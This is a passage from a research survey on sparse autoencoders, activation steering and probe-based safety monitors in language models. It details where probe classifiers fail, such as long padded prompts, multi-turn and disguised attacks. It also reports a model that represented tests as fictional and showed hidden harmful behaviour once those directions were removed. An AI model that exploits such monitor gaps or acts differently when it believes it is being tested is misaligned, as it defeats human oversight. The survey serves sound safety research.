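*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data, where every feature is known. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each data vector combined about 20 of them. When some features were much more common than others, four modern types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them found only 7–9% of the features, almost all very common ones, while the fourth found 43%.

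When all 3,200 features were equally common, the fourth type found 99.9% of them, while another found only three and still explained about 67% of the variance. So the features could be found, but the variance explained gave almost no indication of whether an autoencoder had found them. The artificial features were independent, unlike those in real text, so these recovery rates may not carry over to language models.

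### Scores that partly random autoencoders can match

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the usual scores depend on what an autoencoder learns. They trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three controls. The first kept the decoder directions at their random starting values. The second let them change but kept their cosine similarity with those values at 0.8 or higher. The third fixed the encoder directions at random values and trained only the thresholds and decoder.

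The paper highlights these comparisons:

| Score | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random control |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The interpretability score measures how well a language model can use a latent's description to predict which of 100 passages activate the latent. Random guessing would score 0.5. The causal editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same.

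These results are weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than they seem, because the constraint still lets the decoder directions learn a lot. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have one of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to that start, whereas unrelated directions in this layer typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. The controls with completely fixed decoder directions did worse, explaining 58% of the variance and scoring about 0.6 on causal editing.

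The interpretability score also depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. In the controls with constrained or fixed decoder directions, the encoder was still trained freely. When the encoder directions were random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

The experiment shows that a good score does not prove that the decoder directions are right. Korznikov and colleagues describe this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a judgement of the method itself.

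A more demanding test does separate trained from random directions. Makelov and colleagues used sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to", which GPT-2 should continue with "Anna". They tested whether changing a few latents had the same effect as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a different sentence. Shi and colleagues reported that autoencoders with random decoder directions did markedly worse on this test than trained ones. The test works because it compares each edit with a known effect, so it is hard to extend to concepts for which nobody can construct the right comparison.

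*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits the tests in *SAEBench*. Repeating a test on the same autoencoder with a different random seed should give nearly the same score. The causal editing score varied by 0.2%. Another test measures whether switching off the latents for one concept leaves other concepts intact. Its score varied by 16–39% when the test switched off only a few latents.

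Another score, for removing a misleading cue from a classifier, had the worse problem of ranking an artificial set of latents below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders, even though the set represented a quarter of the true features with exactly the right strengths. The audit advises against using either score. Reconstruction error was the most reliable measure, but the experiments with artificial data show that it can reveal little about the features.

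### What the latents leave out

Researchers often call whatever an autoencoder fails to reconstruct its "dark matter". Shi and colleagues point out that published figures for it measure three different things:

| What researchers measured | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the activation vectors | Claude 3 Sonnet | up to 35% unexplained |
| Paths from input to output, weighted by strength | A model with 18 layers | 39% pass through error terms |
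| Prompts with a satisfying explanation | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about a quarter |

A direction can account for a lot of variance and have almost no effect on the output, or the reverse, so the figures of 65%, 61% and 25% don't measure how much of a language model researchers understand.

Adding latents reduces the unexplained variance, but perhaps not to zero. Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to results for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. By their formula, 16,384 latents leave about 31% of the variance unexplained, a million leave 22%, and no number of latents would leave less than 19%. The 19% limit is an extrapolation for one type of autoencoder, and nobody has shown that superposition causes such a limit.

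They also found that a linear function of the original activation vector could predict between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, averaged over the error's coordinates. It could predict 70–95% of the variation in the error's size. Larger autoencoders mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

None of this would be possible if the error were pure noise. Some of the error probably comes from the sparsity penalty, which makes even correct latents slightly too weak. Features active on most tokens may also be missing, because a latent for them would incur the penalty almost every time.

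The model's behaviour also depends on the reconstruction error. Marks and colleagues (2025) represented parts of small language models as circuits of latents, with separate terms for the errors. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

Anthropic's circuit tracing (2025) had the same problem on a larger scale. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with transcoders in which each latent could contribute to the outputs of its own layer and all later ones. For each prompt, they added error terms to supply whatever the latents missed. These terms make the replacement's output match the original exactly, so the match doesn't show that the latents explain the output.

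The researchers traced the paths through which input tokens affected the output. Weighted by strength, 61% of these paths ran entirely through latents, compared with 37% when each transcoder predicted only its own layer. Much of the improvement may come from shorter paths, which averaged 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. If every step were equally likely to avoid an error term, the chance per step would be about 81% instead of 76%. The method also takes as given which tokens each attention head attends to, so it does not explain that part of the computation.

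Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They judged that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this share is difficult to quantify precisely.

### Failures of the method

None of these results is evidence against superposition. The absorption example shows this most clearly, since its two features have perpendicular directions and each could have its own neuron. The failure comes entirely from the sparsity penalty. Similarly, if a score barely changes when the decoder directions are partly random, that is evidence about the score, not about how the language model stores its features. Shi and colleagues also make this distinction, but they add that curved features and features active on most inputs limit where the usual theory applies.

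The criticism rules out using a list of latents to show that a model lacks a dangerous concept, since the concept may be represented only within other latents. Even a latent with a convincing label may be active when its concept is absent or inactive when the concept is present.

Sparse autoencoders can still suggest concepts that no one thought to look for, which a probe cannot do because someone has to choose its target first. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found a latent for transport infrastructure, a concept few people would have thought to collect labelled examples of. It was active on a bridge where several train lines meet, an underwater tunnel near San Francisco and an aqueduct on the way to Wrexham. Researchers can test these suggestions with a probe or an intervention, so a latent doesn't have to be complete or stable to be useful. But according to Shi and colleagues,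 nobody has measured how much such discoveries improve monitoring.

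## Steering and editing: changing one feature and disturbing others, 2024 to 2026

Researchers test whether a language model uses a direction by changing the model's activation vectors along it and watching the output. Developers could use the same operation to control the model, a practice called steering. For example, someone who finds a direction for flattery might hope to subtract it and make the model flatter less without harming its other abilities.

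Overlapping directions make it difficult to change one feature without disturbing others. But steering also has side effects that don't depend on overlap, and it often fails because the chosen direction is poor.

### What adding a direction does

The simplest kind of steering adds a multiple of a direction **v** to the activation vector at one layer:

**h′** = **h** + α**v**

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α weakens the feature. The later layers then process the altered vector as usual.

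Another kind clamps a latent of a sparse autoencoder. The researcher encodes **h**, replaces the latent's activity *f*ᵢ with a chosen value α, decodes the result, and adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Everything except the change to that latent cancels out:

**h′** = **h** + (α − *f*ᵢ)**d**ᵢ

So clamping also adds a multiple of a direction, but the amount depends on how active the latent already is.

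If a later layer reads another feature *j* along its direction **w**ⱼ, steering changes that reading by α(**v** · **w**ⱼ), which is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, French had the direction (0.71, 0.71), computer code (−0.71, 0.71) and lists (0, 1). Adding the French direction raises the French reading by 1 and does not change the code reading, but it also raises the lists reading by 0.71. Adding (1.41, 0) instead would raise French by 1 without affecting lists, but would lower code by 1.

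With 4,096 dimensions, a researcher could protect many named features in this way, but not a million at once. In the earlier illustration of such a layer, active features had strength 1, two features typically overlapped by 1/64, and a reading above 0.5 counted as a detection. With a million features, steering along one of them has these effects on the others:

| Steering strength | Typical shift in another feature's reading | Absent features that now count as present |
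|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | practically none |
| 10 | 0.16 | about 700 |
| 32 | 0.5 | about 160,000 |

Interference from steering grows in proportion to the steering strength, while interference from many separate features grows with the square root of their number. Steering at strength 10 therefore causes as much interference as 100 ordinary active features. Researchers also usually steer at every token, which repeats the same false readings throughout the text.

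At low steering strengths, the biases and nonlinear functions of later layers may remove most of these small shifts. Steering would then work with few side effects up to a certain strength and quickly get worse beyond it.

### Side effects without overlap

Adding a large enough steering vector does damage even if no feature directions overlap. Most language models rescale the activation vector to a standard length before each layer processes it. If the added vector is perpendicular to the original and three times as long, their sum is √10, or about 3.2, times as long as the original. Rescaling then shrinks every original feature to about 32% of its former strength, and weak features may fall below the thresholds of later layers. Those layers were also not trained on vectors like this, so their response is hard to predict.

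Turning up a feature can introduce the intended concept where it is irrelevant. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give examples from Gemma 2 9B in *Steering LLMs?*. With a latent for alcohol turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French, then warned the user not to drink too much. With a latent for China turned up, it answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. They call steering of this kind "an exercise in *controlled* damage".

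A direction with less overlap would not have prevented the warning about alcohol, although steering only in relevant contexts might have. Interference is harder to separate from the effects of an unusually large push, because both grow with the steering strength. Comparing against a push in a random direction does not separate them either, since a random direction also overlaps with the model's features. None of the steering experiments described here measures how much of the damage each causes.

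### AxBench: steering against simple alternatives

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with ordinary ways of controlling a model. They tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 9 billion. They took 500 concepts for each layer from a public list of labels for sparse autoencoder latents. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that included it, and 72 ordinary responses from the Gemma models served as examples without it.

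To test steering, the researchers gave the Gemma models everyday instructions while steering them towards a concept. Another language model then gave each response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which a low rating reduces more than it would an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half.

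They also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text. Some negative examples were deliberately difficult, with a related word used in a different sense. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
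| Rank-one fine-tuning | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Latent with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Asking the model to include the concept worked best by a wide margin. Prompting scored about 0.7 in the smaller model and almost 1.1 in the larger one, while the best single-direction method did not improve with model size. For every steering method, stronger steering made the model follow instructions less well.

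The linear probe was one of the best detectors but almost the worst tool for steering, because detection and steering need different directions. A good probe's direction points away from other features that would cause false readings, as (1.41, 0) does for lists in the example above. Adding that direction to the activation vector also pushes the vector away from those features, which suppresses code in the example.

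The difference of means avoids this problem in the ideal case. It subtracts the average activation vector of texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. If activation vectors are sums of feature directions, the result is

Σⱼ (average *f*ⱼ with the concept − average *f*ⱼ without it) **w**ⱼ

If the two sets of texts differ only in the concept, every other term in the difference of means is zero, and the result points exactly along the concept's direction, however much that direction overlaps with others. Real texts differ in other ways, so the result includes related features too. This may explain why the difference of means steered better than the probe while detecting concepts equally well.

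The detection scores are less impressive than they look, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. It scored this high partly because text written by a language model has statistical quirks that reveal the concept.

Rank-one fine-tuning, introduced by Wu and colleagues, also steers by adding a single direction, but it learns that direction in training. The direction is trained both to detect the concept and, when added, to make the model likely to produce the example responses. This method scored more than twice as high as the difference of means in the same layers of the same models. Unavoidable overlap affects every direction, including the learned one, so the others did badly largely because they were poor choices. Training on the responses is not enough by itself, since a simpler method that only learned a vector to make those responses likely scored 0.026.

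Wu and colleagues say that poor labels at least partly caused the latents' low scores. An automated process produces the labels, and it tends to describe single words and miss abstract concepts. For the smaller model, the researchers also had to use autoencoders trained on a version of it without instruction tuning.

### Choosing better latents

Jørgensen and Hansen set out to show that latents can steer much better than this. They labelled latents using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and each tag, they checked whether the latent was active on a large share of the words in posts with that tag and rarely in other posts. They ignored tags with few posts, removed latents that seemed to have little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs.

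They then steered two layers of Gemma 2 9B and scored the results as AxBench does. For several forums, the chosen latents did about as well as LoRA, which had scored about 0.6 on this model. Latents had scored below 0.2 on the same model in the original benchmark. Prompting still did better than the chosen latents.

The new tags were easier than the old labels, and prompting also improved with them. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore looked separately at the rating for how well a response included the concept. Prompting and latents got similar ratings with the new tags, but their ratings had differed clearly with the old labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also compared their chosen latents with random ones while keeping the old labels. The chosen latents again did better, so their method finds better latents as well as better labels.

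They were surprised that first removing the latents with weak effects on the output made little difference. Latents chosen only for matching a topic usually worked well for steering towards it. This seems to contradict AxBench, where using labelled examples to choose latents greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

AxBench starts with a concept and looks for the best latent for it, even if none matches well. Jørgensen and Hansen instead compared all latents with all tags and kept the 50 best pairs, so they could leave out any topic the autoencoder represents badly. Their result is good evidence that some latents steer well. It is much weaker evidence that a developer who needs to control one particular behaviour will find a suitable latent, especially since latents can miss cases through absorption or change between training runs.

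The method also did not transfer to Llama 3.1 8B, which could not be steered well with the available autoencoders. The scores are a little noisy too. For example, when a latent labelled "cavalry" was turned up, Gemma explained the ambiguous sentence "the chicken is ready to eat" partly by writing about a hungry horse. The judge scored this 0 on whether it included the concept, although a horse is clearly related to cavalry.

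Latents may work better when the target is narrow. Wu and colleagues cite Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who used latents to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a kind of search pattern, in its code. Karvonen and colleagues reported that no other method they tested gave better control without doing more harm to the model's other abilities.

### Detecting an error without correcting it

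A developer might want to steer a model away from false answers instead of towards a topic. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested this on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 trivia questions and trained probes to predict from its activation vectors whether its answer would be wrong. They then calculated the difference between the average vectors for wrong and right answers, and added or subtracted it at three strengths each just before the model began to answer. Steering corrected none of the wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and setting.

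Roy and colleagues give two possible explanations, which their experiment cannot distinguish. The direction might accompany errors without causing them, or their steering method might have been wrong, since they changed the vector at only one layer and one position.

The first explanation is plausible even if the probe works well. A direction that indicates the answer will be wrong need not contain information about the right answer. If the model never learned who won a race, shifting its internal state to look more confident will not supply the name. Steering could only help with questions where the model has stored the right answer but gives another one.

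Still, the exact zero is a reason to take the second explanation seriously. Steering strong enough to change many answers should correct a few wrong ones by chance, particularly in the models that already answered many questions correctly. It would help to know how often steering changed the answer at all.

The probes were also mediocre. The best probe for each model scored between 0.58 and 0.73, on the same scale as the AxBench detection scores. In all five models with at least 410 million parameters, the probability the model assigned to its own answer predicted errors better than the probe did. For the largest Pythia model, this probability scored 0.76 and the probe 0.66. A direction that separates right from wrong answers this poorly is not very promising for steering.

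So the result rules out one simple method in fairly small models. Steering did improve truthfulness on another set of questions in earlier work by Li and colleagues, which Roy and colleagues cite. Overlap may have contributed to the failure, but the experiment did not test for it.

### The small part of a concept that moves the answer

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), researchers at Anthropic looked for the part of a concept's representation that affects a model's output. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated the average effect, over 1,000 texts, of a small change in the activation vector on that token's score, either immediately or later in the text. This gives one direction per token, representing the model's readiness to output that token at some point. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

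To get a vector for a concept, they took the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then approximated this vector as a sum of up to 16 of the word directions. The sum accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

To compare the two parts, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. While it did so, they swapped the concept it had chosen for another. In a second test, the model had to infer an unstated concept to reach an answer. For example, to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, it has to think of a spider, and swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. For this test, they took the unstated concept's vector from several prompts that imply it, and the vector's word part made up about 10–15% of the variance.

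| What the researchers swapped | Naming: new item among the top five outputs | Inference: new answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Word directions alone | 88% | 60% |
| Word part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant word directions held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to recreate the word part. When the researchers prevented this, the remainder had almost no effect.

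The method partly guarantees the naming result, because the word directions were chosen for their effect on words. The inference test is more informative, since the model never outputs the swapped word. The remainder also mattered more in that test.

In the naming test, the researchers also rescaled all changes to the same size. This is a fair way to compare directions, but a part with 6–7% of the variance has only about a quarter of the vector's length, so rescaling enlarged it about fourfold relative to the rest. The test shows that a push along the word part is far more effective than an equally large push along the rest, but not that the word part has 59/5 times as much effect in the unaltered model.

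### Why swapping can be gentler than adding

The swaps avoid some of the side effects of ordinary steering. Let **v**₁ be the direction for the old concept and **v**₂ the one for the new concept, and let *a* and *b* be how much of each the activation vector contains. The researchers calculate *a* and *b* together, so an overlap between the two directions does not distort them. Exchanging the two amounts changes the vector by

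(*a* − *b*)(**v**₂ − **v**₁)

The size of the change depends on how strongly the old concept was present, so the swap rarely pushes the model far outside its usual range. The swap also leaves a third feature's reading unchanged if that feature overlaps equally with both concepts. Swapping soccer for rugby, for instance, should hardly affect a general feature for sport.

The formula also implies that a swap does little if the model barely represents the old concept along its word direction. The researchers tested this by changing one concept in many questions. Swapping France for China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the intended answer, and doubling the size of the change raised this to 101. As expected, most failures occurred where the old concept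 was weakly present along its word direction. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

Even a successful swap does not replace a concept everywhere in the model. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced Spanish with French in its activations for the question. The model then identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still produced fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence.

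This means that the most prominent part of a concept vector may be the wrong part to change when steering. The difference of means includes a large part that barely affects what the model says but can still interfere with other features. Changing only the part that affects the model's words might have the same effect with a smaller intervention.

If a developer tries to remove a concept by deleting only the word part, the model may stop mentioning the concept but still use it in other ways, as it did with Spanish. Asking the model about the concept would not reveal this. The method also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it is poorly suited to many of the behaviours that developers want to control.

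The researchers nevertheless found a use for such deletions in safety testing. The model sometimes internally represented a test scenario as "fake" or "fictional", and they report that removing the directions for these concepts could bring out harmful behaviour that had otherwise stayed hidden.

### Training as an intervention

Steering affects a model only while the researcher is altering its activations, but training changes the weights, so its side effects remain. These side effects can be helpful. The Anthropic researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. After training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the model's internal representations, and deleting the directions for these words largely reversed the improvement.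 The effect of training spread because the model used the same representations for speaking and for deciding what to do, not because unrelated features happened to overlap.

The best-known harmful side effect is catastrophic forgetting, where a network that learns a new task loses its ability to do an old one. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe three ways this can happen to a single feature. The feature's vector can rotate towards those of other features, which increases overlap. It can shorten, which they call fading. Or its direction can change while later layers still use the old one, even though the feature remains recoverable.

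They studied this in a simple model that reads the sum of feature directions along a direction **p** to produce its output. With squared error, one training step on one example changes the direction of feature *i* by

η × (correct output − model's output) × *f*ᵢ × **p**

where η is the learning rate. A feature that is absent from the new task has *f*ᵢ = 0, so training leaves its direction alone. Every feature that is present moves along the same line, **p**, even if it is useless for the new task. Forgetting should therefore be mild when two tasks use entirely different features and severe when they share features but use them in conflicting ways. Weight decay adds another risk, since it also shrinks the directions of absent features.

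Masip and colleagues confirmed this on five artificial tasks. When all tasks activated the same features but each depended on different ones, the old features faded and overlapped more, and the network forgot much more. Reading more outputs from the same layer made this worse because it left fewer directions in which the features could stay unchanged. Networks with several layers forgot some of what they had learned even when the tasks shared no features, so the result for absent features does not fully hold there.

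The researchers then studied a transformer-based image classifier as it learned to distinguish five pairs of image classes, one pair after another. They tracked its features with a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns one list of latents for several versions of a network. As the network learned new tasks, the important latents for old tasks became weaker, but their overlap hardly changed. Rebuilding the final readout to fit the latents' new directions restored accuracy on the first task but barely helped with the others, so most of the lost accuracy seemed to come from the latents weakening.

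Overlap was higher when the network had to choose between the classes of all tasks instead of just two, so the importance of overlap depends on the task. Masip and colleagues call their results preliminary. They followed only the five most important latents for each task, and crosscoders may be as unstable as other sparse autoencoders. They also did not test a language model, so their results do not show whether narrow fine-tuning would damage a language model's other abilities mainly through overlap or through fading.

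## Filters that read activations: how they are built and how well they work, 2024 to 2026

Developers can also read a model's activation vectors without changing them. An activation monitor does this with a probe or a set of latents, and flags or blocks inputs and outputs while the language model is in use. In AxBench, linear probes were among the best detectors, though they steered badly. By early 2026, Google had deployed probes in Gemini, and Anthropic had tried them on a month of real traffic to Claude.

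The main advantage of probes is that they add little computation. A separate language model that screens every conversation has to read all the text again, which can double the computation if it is as capable as the model it guards (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). A probe reuses activation vectors that the guarded model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. A probe can also score each token as the model writes it, so the system can stop a harmful answer before it is complete.

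### Building a monitor

A developer starts with texts labelled as harmful or harmless. Real examples of serious misuse are scarce, so a language model often writes them. The developer then runs the texts through the guarded model, records the activation vectors at one or more layers, and fits a direction **w** and a bias *b*. The probe's score for a token with activation vector **h** is

*z* = **w** · **h** + *b*

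The function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns this score into a probability. Training adjusts **w** and *b* so that harmful texts get high probabilities and harmless ones get low probabilities. The developer also has to decide how to combine the scores of many tokens into one, and how high the result must be before the system acts.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write the training examples and discarded those where a few words were enough to predict the label. They then trained the probes on activations from layer 31 of the 80 in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

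They tested the probes on quite different texts, including medical records and conversations about mental health. The probes did about as well as separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the compute. Adding 32 labelled examples from the same sources as the test texts improved the probes, and with more examples they beat the best language model that was only prompted. The test was easier than real traffic would be, because GPT-4o also labelled the test texts and the researchers left out the ambiguous ones.

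### Why the false-alarm rate matters so much

Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are harmful and a monitor catches 90 of them. The number of false alarms then depends on how often it flags harmless conversations:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Harmful conversations caught | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
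| 0.01% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |

A monitor that is wrong about only 1% of harmless conversations is therefore wrong about 99% of the conversations it flags.

The detection score used in AxBench is the chance that a text with the property gets a higher reading than one without it, and it can hide this problem. A monitor that scores 5% of harmless texts above every harmful one and the other 95% below has a detection score of 0.95, but it cannot catch any harmful text without also flagging at least 5% of the harmless ones. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a modified score that covers only false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives extra weight to the low ones.

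McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had a detection score above 0.95 on their development texts. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations in their tests, while the best language model caught 55%. They concluded that neither should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

### Combining the scores of many tokens

Averaging is the simplest way to combine token scores, but it works badly on long texts. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores +2 and each ordinary token scores −2. A request of 100 tokens averages +2 on its own, but the average falls to −1.96 if 10,000 ordinary tokens surround it.

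Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms on long texts. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores very high, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of containing one, while a text of 900,000 tokens almost certainly does.

A moving average is a compromise. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues average each new token's probability with the running average so far, and use the highest value that this average reaches. Starting from zero, one token with a probability of 1 raises the average to 0.5, and three in a row raise it to 0.875, so an isolated spike counts for less than a consistent signal. They tested this on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet models, with prompts that sought information about biological weapons. The moving average did about as well as separate classifiers costing roughly 2% to 9% as much to run as the guarded model. The plain average did worse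 than their smallest classifier, which cost 0.6% as much. (These cost figures are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the real ones confidential.)

An attention probe learns how to score each token and how much that token should count. McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of combining token scores. The attention probe did best on their development texts, slightly ahead of a plain average and an average weighted towards high-scoring tokens. Probes that read only the last token did consistently badly.

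But long texts can dilute the signal in an attention probe too. Suppose each of the 20 tokens in a harmful request gets 150 times the weight of an ordinary token. Together they have 75% of the total weight in a text with 1,000 ordinary tokens, but only 0.3% in one with 900,000.

### The Gemini probes on long prompts

Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found that this dilution was a serious problem in practice. They trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These are hard to detect because they closely resemble legitimate security work. The training set had 3,175 examples, none of them long. The test sets included both short prompts and prompts padded with large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

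| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, highest scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
| Attention probe, ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
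| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The weighted error covers several further test sets. It counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

The attention probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. Using its highest token scores instead of its weighted average caught every long attack but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The researchers selected a design that calculates a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. Text outside a window can't dilute a request inside it, and neighbouring tokens can offset a single token's odd score.

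Changing only how the probe combined its token scores was enough to recover the signal in long contexts, so the activation vectors still contained it. Superposition was therefore not the main cause of the long-context misses, though overlapping features could have caused some of the high scores on harmless tokens.

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. An automated search needed fewer resources. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones, tried about 2,500 probe designs. Its final design had a weighted error of 2.5% without training on long prompts.

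In the paper's results, one probe had a weighted error of 2.5%, compared with 2.0% for Flash, although according to one passage of the paper that probe outperformed all the language models. The probes came close to Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The selected probe also flagged 7% of a set of legitimate security questions, compared with 14% for Flash. On other tests it did much worse than Flash, missing 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 14% for Flash, and 42% of requests that another model had disguised, compared with 21% for Flash.

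### Passing doubtful cases to a larger classifier

Developers can get most of the accuracy of a language model at a fraction of the cost by using the two in sequence, an arrangement called a cascade. A cheap probe reads everything and passes only some cases to an expensive classifier. The average cost is

cost of the probe + share passed on × cost of the classifier

If the probe uses almost no compute and passes 5% of cases to the compute-heavy classifier, the two together use about a twentieth of the compute needed to run the classifier on all traffic. The probe can use a low threshold, because a false alarm only leads to some extra computation. The risk is that the probe misses a harmful conversation, which the classifier then never checks.

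Kramár and colleagues rely on the probe alone when its score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and pass the prompts in between to Flash. Passing 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. They estimate that a cascade can outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Their findings informed the probes that Google deployed against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. They studied only users' inputs and left monitoring of the model's answers to future work.

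Anthropic's first filters of this kind were separate language models. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), they added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described a system that begins with a linear probe that reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores the answer as the model writes it, so it must make a decision at every token, but each training label describes a whole exchange. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless question and only one later becomes harmful, ordinary training pushes the predicted probability of harm for the shared opening towards 50%.

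To solve this, they average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the error at each position by e^*z*, where *z* is the averaged score. A position with a score of −3 then counts about 400 times less than one with a score of +3. Scoring the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless therefore adds almost nothing to the training error, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a lot. In tests on recorded attacks, averaging and weighting both helped, and using all layers worked better than using fewer.

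When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare this with three earlier designs:

| System | Computation, relative to the first | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.073% |
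| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 0.050% figure comes from December 2025, when the system scored real traffic without acting on the scores. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of that traffic.

In the third system, the small classifier used about 77% of the compute, and the larger one, which read about 10% of traffic, used the rest. Replacing the small classifier with a probe that needs almost no compute, and sending 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier instead of 10%, should lower the relative compute from 27.8 to about 3.5, which matches the reported figure.

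Anthropic's public summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that added computation fell overall from 23.7% to about 1%, and the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05%. The probe accounts for much of the drop in computation but not for the drop in refusals, because the refusal rate had already reached 0.036% before the probe replaced the small classifier. On its own, the probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

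Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the new system. At the previous system's rate, they would have found 1.7. This suggests that using less compute didn't make the filter much weaker, but it doesn't show that the filter became stronger.

Combining a probe with a classifier also worked better than combining two classifiers, because the probe's and the classifier's mistakes were less alike. McKenzie and colleagues similarly found that having a language model review the cases where the probe's output was least certain improved the results, even when the language model was worse than the probe.

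### Monitors built on latents

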